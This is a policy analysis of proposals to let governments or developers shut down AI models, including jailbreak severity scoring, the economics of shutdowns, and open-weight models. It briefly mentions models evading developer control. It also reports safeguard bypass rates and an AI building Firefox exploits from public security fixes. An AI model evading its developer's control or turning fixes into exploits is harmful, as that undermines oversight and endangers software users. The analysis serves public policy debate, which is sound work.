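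SB 1047 left the shutdown decision to the developer, although the state's Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. It focused more on misuse than Lieu's bill does, since the harms it listed included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million test in the AI Kill Switch Act.

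Under the EU's AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine, must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This duty, which does not apply yet, covers individual systems in use, such as one hospital's diagnostic tool. A separate provision lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market where necessary. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's introductory notes list both deliberate misuse and loss of control among the risks of these models, so the Commission does not have to classify misuse as loss of control to act on it.

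China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with misuse and illegal content. A provider that finds someone using its service illegally must report it and respond, for example by restricting or ending that person's access. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. They can also have other agencies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice can mean blocking them. The grounds are much wider than physical danger, because the rules also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power.

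### The US proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could keep a model off the market without proving that it was dangerous.

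The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, includes emergency powers for what Jacobs calls "serious and immediate danger". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises due process. Hashim and colleagues call the third bill, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive. None of the three would override stronger state laws. In September, however, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws and also let the government block unsafe models.

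Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to a Politico report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to block the model.

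Anthropic's draft bill addresses misuse directly and lets the government act before an incident, but its thresholds are high. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company for proposing a test that a court can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Anthropic had lost two models to a government order four months earlier, so it had an obvious interest in making the next order harder to issue.

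| Law or proposal | Grounds for stopping a model | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | DHS, with court review afterwards | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | New Commerce Department regulator | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | The model lacks approval or is dangerous | New Commerce Department regulator | Introduced in the Senate |
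| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Shown to lawmakers |
| SB 1047 (California) | Conditions the developer wrote in advance | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of the rules or serious risk | European Commission | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The overseer sees a need to stop | The person overseeing the system | Not yet applicable |
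| China's generative AI rules | Serious or uncorrected violations | Regulators | In force |

### Speed and due process

Supporters of a power like the one in Lieu's bill can point out that a dangerous system will keep acting while officials wait for a hearing. An agent that acts once a second takes 86,400 actions in a day. Anthropic's route through evaluators and a judge is reasonable for an unreleased model but too slow for one that is already attacking other companies.

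Critics can answer that a mistaken order also does damage quickly. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a government shutdown could interrupt any business that has no substitute ready. Even if the AI company wins in court two months later, its customers will have lost two months of service.

A law could let a shutdown order take effect immediately but expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Officials could stop a runaway system and then have three days to produce evidence. A mistaken order would expire even if DHS did not withdraw it.

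### Companies, officials and politics

No law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, according to Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the kill-switch bill (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). OpenAI's staff had a warning in June but let the evaluation continue, so leaving the decision to the company has failed at least once. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents and that the government should set binding standards.

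The bill's supporters also argue that it would help the industry. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network said "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust agents with more important work if someone can stop them. This is plausible, but if customers already paid more for a reliable switch, companies would have good reason to build one without a law. The argument is stronger if customers can't judge a switch for themselves and need the government to check it.

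The main arguments for leaving the decision to companies are practical, and they support letting companies act first but not giving them the final say. Companies have the logs, and their engineers know which machines to stop. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that even with a law, the government would depend on companies' cooperation. But an official could overrule a company's decision to keep a system running without knowing how to stop the servers.

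The more serious worry is that officials would use the power against companies they dislike. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived, and although the administration denied any connection, outsiders had no good way to check. The Secretary of Homeland Security is a political appointee, and the term "unintended goal" is so broad that a determined official could probably find an incident at any large AI company. The bill would also exempt companies' submissions from freedom of information laws, which would protect trade secrets but make an unfair order harder to expose. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified.

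Lieu responds that officials need a clear authority and process. The June order supports this point, because the government shut the models down without a shutdown law, using export controls that had no list of incidents and no timetable for appeals. However, the AI Kill Switch Act would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again, so an administration that found the Act's conditions inconvenient could avoid them.

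Congress could prevent this by making the new power the only power to order a shutdown. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Whether that is wise depends on how well lawmakers can predict what will go wrong, because an exclusive list of grounds protects companies from improvised orders but leaves officials unable to act on a danger nobody listed.

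### Models an order cannot reach

DHS could send an order to Anthropic's headquarters and expect a response within hours, but a Chinese developer with no American staff or assets could ignore such an order. The government might still stop American companies from hosting the model, but the developer's own service would keep running abroad. An EU withdrawal is similarly limited because it leaves the model available outside the EU. No order could recall weights that people have already downloaded.

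Critics can reasonably conclude that a shutdown law would mostly burden companies that already obey the law, while attackers would move to models the law can't reach. Supporters can reply that the most capable models are hosted, and that a system that escapes its developer's control would most likely be one of them. This reply works well for loss of control but is less convincing for misuse, because an attacker can switch to any other model that is good enough for the job.

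### Scoring a jailbreak

Both sides of this argument need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. The severity scale that Anthropic proposed in June, and is drafting with other companies, uses four criteria:

1. **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take someone beyond what they could do with existing tools, including weaker models? The score is high if it would speed up even an expert.
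2. **Breadth.** For how many different attacks does the same technique work?
3. **Ease of weaponisation.** How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? One that works on a single prompt scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries.
4. **Discoverability.** How easily can someone get hold of the technique? It scores high if it is already online and low if finding it takes specialist knowledge.

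Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker would get from a jailbreak, while ease and discoverability describe how soon it could become a practical problem. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity.

The Amazon bypass would probably have scored low on capability gain, since weaker models could match it, and fairly low on ease. This supports Anthropic's view that the shutdown was an overreaction. But the scale scores only what testers have demonstrated, so it can't show whether the officials were right to worry about a better bypass.

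The June proposal also doesn't explain how to combine the scores, and the method affects how jailbreaks rank. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5. A devastating, broad jailbreak that is hard to use and known to one expert scores 5, 5, 1 and 1, while a middling one scores 3 on everything. Adding the scores gives both jailbreaks 12, but multiplying them gives the devastating one 25 and the middling one 81. A government would also want someone other than the developer to do the scoring, because a low score would keep the developer's product on sale.

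### A rule for deciding

A severity score still doesn't show whether a shutdown is worth its cost. The following rule is illustrative, and no government uses it. Let *C* be the cost of the outage, *H* the harm that might occur, and *e* the share of that harm the shutdown would avert. If the chance of harm is *p*, a shutdown prevents *p* × *e* × *H* of harm on average. It is worth ordering when this exceeds *C*, which means when

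*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

Suppose an outage costs $50 million, the possible harm is $1 billion, and a shutdown would avert 40% of it. The shutdown is worth its cost if the probability of harm is above 50 / (0.4 × 1,000), or 12.5%. If attackers can easily switch to another model, the shutdown might avert only 10% of the harm, which raises the threshold to 50%. If it would avert only 5%, the threshold is 100%, so the shutdown would break even only if the harm were certain.

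Anthropic and the government disagreed partly about *e*. It was close to zero if the danger was the bypass that Amazon found, because attackers could use Kimi instead. It was much higher if the danger was a jailbreak that exposed all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, which had no obvious substitute. The AI Kill Switch Act sets figures for deaths and damage but does not require officials to consider whether the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic's draft requires an "imminent" risk, which leaves open whether a 10% chance would be enough.

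The rule also favours milder steps where they exist. Suppose that disabling only the model's ability to run code would cost $5 million and avert 30% of the harm. That step is worth taking once the chance of harm passes about 1.7%. A full shutdown would cost another $45 million and avert only a further 10% of the harm, so it is worth ordering only if the chance is above 45%. Between those two figures, officials should order the milder step and leave the rest of the model running.

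Nobody can measure *p* accurately for an event that has never happened, and the people deciding may not count all the costs. A company that would bear the whole $50 million cost of an outage, but only a tenth of the harm, would calculate a threshold of 125% and never order a shutdown. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but would feel only a tenth of the cost of an outage, would order one at 1.25%. Both could be sincere, which is a good reason to have a judge review the official's decision and an official review the company's.

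## Effects on open models, research and competition

Identity checks, monitoring and kill switches work only if someone controls a model after its release. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control, so a law requiring all three safeguards for every model would in effect ban open weights. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which models to exempt, and whether safeguards on hosted models are worth requiring if people can download a similar model a few months later.

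### What the duties would require

An open-weight developer could ask for ID before each download, but the first person to pass the check could share the file with anyone. A shutdown duty is even harder to meet. California's SB 1047 excluded copies outside the developer's control, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no such exclusion. The U.S. House text would require DHS to consider how developers make their weights available when deciding which companies and systems to cover. If DHS did not exclude downloaded copies, a large company that both hosted a model and published its weights could have a duty it could not meet.

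The bill covers companies that offer a model through an API or a similar service, so a developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside it. But a cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model could be covered if it earned enough from the model. That makes sense, because the cloud company can stop the copies it runs and the developer can't.

The bill exempts a university that offers a model only for academic use. Even without the exemption, a university running a downloaded model on its own machines could meet most of these duties, since staff and students already log in and someone can turn the machines off. A rule based on nationality, like the June order, would be much harder to follow. Many research groups include foreign students, and the university would have to establish who was allowed to use the model before anyone started work.

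A small firm with one server can turn it off easily, but keeping someone available to do it is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so it takes at least five people working 40 hours each to keep one on duty at all times. Five salaries are a small cost for OpenAI, but five people are half the staff of a ten-person startup.

Most proposed exemptions depend on the developer's size. The AI Kill Switch Act has a $500 million revenue threshold and requires DHS to consider the burden on small businesses. The July text of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act (US House of Representatives, 2026) provides for outside assessments of "very large" frontier developers. Dario Amodei prefers to base exemptions on a model's capability. In a July statement from Anthropic, he supported mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with a full exemption for less capable ones, such as those from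 startups and academia.

Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, so Amodei's test, which is based on a model's abilities, tracks the danger more closely. But someone has to measure those abilities before knowing whether the model is exempt, so regulators would need a simple first screen, such as the computing power used in training.

### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Google and OpenAI soon signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. By early August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

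The letter argues that open weights let outsiders examine a model and find its flaws, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and lower the cost of building on advanced AI. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. The June shutdown is good evidence for this warning, since one government letter cut off every customer of two models in an evening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that open models "enable sovereignty", as Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, since it would sell more chips if more organisations ran their own models.

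The signatories' best recent example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. The company has since disclosed that it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026). It then completed the work with an open model from Z.ai. Z.ai also reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). The count is Z.ai's own, but it suggests that defenders gain a lot from a model that anyone can run.

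Open weights also help researchers. The tests of how easily retraining removes a model's safeguards, for example, required access to the model's weights. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader on one index of general ability, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. A university laboratory can therefore study fairly strong models on its own equipment, without asking a company for permission.

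Mozilla also gives examples of independence. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. These examples are good reasons to exempt small and specialised models, but much weaker reasons to publish a model that can write exploits.

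### The case for limits

The open letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei gives this loss of control as the reason open models may carry more risk.

Amodei nevertheless opposes banning open models, and says Anthropic has never asked for a ban. Some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei points out that this would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The argument is convincing, and more so because Anthropic would probably have profited from the ban.

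GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is the strongest evidence on this side. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a test by the security company Irregular also supports their concern about the model's abilities. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models.

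The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter says it does, because defenders need models as capable as those used against them. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly but a defence would take years to organise. The letter's examples come mostly from software, where a defender can fix a flaw in days. Both sides may be right about the field they have in mind.

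### How far behind open models are

A common objection is that controls on hosted models are pointless because open models catch up. The strength of this objection depends on how long catching up takes, and estimates of that time vary with the test used.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on an index of general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the lag on its own index since January 2026. Mozilla estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two other estimates cover only hacking skills. One is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the other is from the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis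 finds* (2026).

| What the estimate covers | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best US open model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking skills | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
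| Hacking skills | UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | 4–7 months |

The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

The true gap may be wider than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. The lag is also longer for people who have only a gaming computer than for those who can rent a server. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of up to a year for models that fit on consumer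 hardware.

Raschka's figures also show that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 148 days after Fable 5's release, scored higher than Fable 5. Even if the government had made the June shutdown of Fable 5 permanent, anyone with enough hardware could still have had a better overall model within five months of that release, though not necessarily one that was better at hacking.

Safeguards on hosted models may also affect how far open models lag behind them. Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, to make the model's reasoning harder to extract. If such measures work, open models will catch up more slowly, but nobody can yet tell by how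 much, because open-weight developers also make progress of their own.

### What a few months can buy

A delay is useful if defenders can use the time. Attackers had no comparable open model between the restricted launch of Mythos Preview in April and the arrival of GLM-5.3. During those months, Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

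Defenders need time to fix the flaws they find, so the length of the delay matters. Suppose they find 10,000 flaws at the start and can fix 50 a day. After four months, the general lag, they have fixed about 6,000, and an open model that arrives then can help attackers find the other 4,000. After seven months, the longest estimate of the lag for hacking skills, they have fixed all 10,000.

The benefit came from limiting who could use the model, not from shutting it down. A full shutdown delays attackers but also takes the model away from defenders, as it did for two weeks in June. Officials would gain from the delay only if they quickly restored trusted defenders' access.

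Even a long delay can't help with flaws that nobody has found or created yet. It also does little about the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix in its code and users receiving the update. An attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong, then attack users who haven't updated. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this to Firefox. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt and used only information that was public when each version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer.

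Each attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, so a beginner could not necessarily have done it for $1,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same total spending. The Firefox result is still worrying because the fastest attempt took only 12 hours. If a fix waits a week for the next update, an attacker that fast has six and a half days to use the exploit.

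Shutting down a hosted model would not have prevented these attacks, since GLM-5.3 was already available to download. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome both now update weekly. The experiment also helped defenders. The attacks on the most recent versions used a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed.

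A delay of a few months helps even less in biology. If Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus would take years, a lag of four to seven months would end long before the defence was ready. Preventing the release of a dangerous open model therefore matters more in biology than delaying it.

Controls on the newest hacking abilities therefore have some value, because defenders can use the delay. The objection that controls are pointless is much stronger for older abilities. A fraudster who needs a model to write convincing messages can already download one, so a provider that bans that person mostly protects its own service.

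### Costs, lost access and customers who switch

Most of the evidence on compliance costs is indirect. Mozilla reported a survey of about 1,400 developers in which 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, and 27% named the cost of computing. The first answer combines three different concerns, and no question covered identity checks or kill switches. Developers who had stopped using open models cited compliance about as often as those who still used them, so it doesn't seem to be why people stop.

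Fixed costs are still likely to favour large companies. A compliance programme costing $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 40% at one earning $5 million. Closed providers also tend to include security certifications and zero data retention in what they sell, whereas a firm running an open model has to arrange these itself.

Nearly 200 US startups have warned that a broad ban on Chinese open models would raise their costs and reduce competition, according to Ofonagoro's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. They have an obvious interest in cheap models, but the warning is plausible because the best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's figures. As of October, the government had not banned Chinese open models or blacklisted their developers. Zhou describes a narrower response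 that includes limits on government purchases.

Access rules have also shut out foreign researchers and customers, most clearly in June. An organisation outside the United States that uses Claude depends on both Anthropic and the US government for continued access. If it downloads Kimi, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can switch off its copy. It still depends on Moonshot for new versions, so open weights protect it better against a sudden loss of service than against falling behind.

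There is less evidence that customers have switched because someone cut off their access. Soni and Singh reported in July that Hugging Face's experience had raised fears that American restrictions would drive customers to Chinese rivals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that the company had turned to a Chinese model only after American ones failed it. But that was one company with an unusual task, and it switched because of refusals, not a shutdown.

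Open models became more popular that summer. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, DeepSeek overtook Google in August to become the most requested developer. Eight of the ten most used models there had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the June shutdown, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Open models are usually cheaper, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Ramp's spending data, which cover ordinary businesses better than OpenRouter's data do, showed only a slight shift towards open and Chinese models in July.

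### Middle courses

Kevin Bocek, who proposed the identity-linked kill switch, also argued in the same 2023 interview with ITPro that restricting open models would leave innovation to attackers. The two positions are compatible if the switch is expected to protect only a company's own copy of a model. Reducing the risk from other copies requires different measures, most of which must be taken before the weights are public.

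A developer can release a model in stages, as Z.ai did when it first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). This gives defenders a head start and lets the developer reconsider the wider release if a partner finds something alarming. But the head start was short. Z.ai announced the model in mid-August and had released it by late September with the weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues tested. A staged release would help more if the developer waited until the most serious flaws had fixes, but a developer competing for customers has little reason to wait.

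Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. Amodei also mentions recent research on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. Neither method lets the developer respond to a danger it discovers later.

Vetted access to a hosted model keeps that ability. Hugging Face, for example, should face fewer refusals now that it has joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme, as Open Source For You reported. Vetted access is a good substitute for open weights when a defender only needs answers, but a poor one for a researcher who wants to retrain a model or a foreign customer worried about another government order.

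Companies that host open models could also check their customers and monitor requests, but they don't seem to be doing this well yet. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards or refusals at any provider, including Z.ai, while developing their Firefox attacks. They had described the work as a security exercise, but an attacker could do the same. Voluntary checks have little effect if customers can move to a less careful host, so a rule covering all hosts would work better. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosting companies are plausibly one of these, though they can't stop anyone with enough hardware to run the models themselves.

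Testing before release is the most important of these measures for an open model, because it is the developer's last chance to withhold the model. But in August, the White House told American AI companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). The US government can't force a Chinese developer to submit a model, and Amodei acknowledges that effective testing would need China's agreement. He thinks an agreement on biological weapons may be possible, because they threaten China too. Without an agreement, the government can test these models only after their release. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about a month after Z.ai announced the model.
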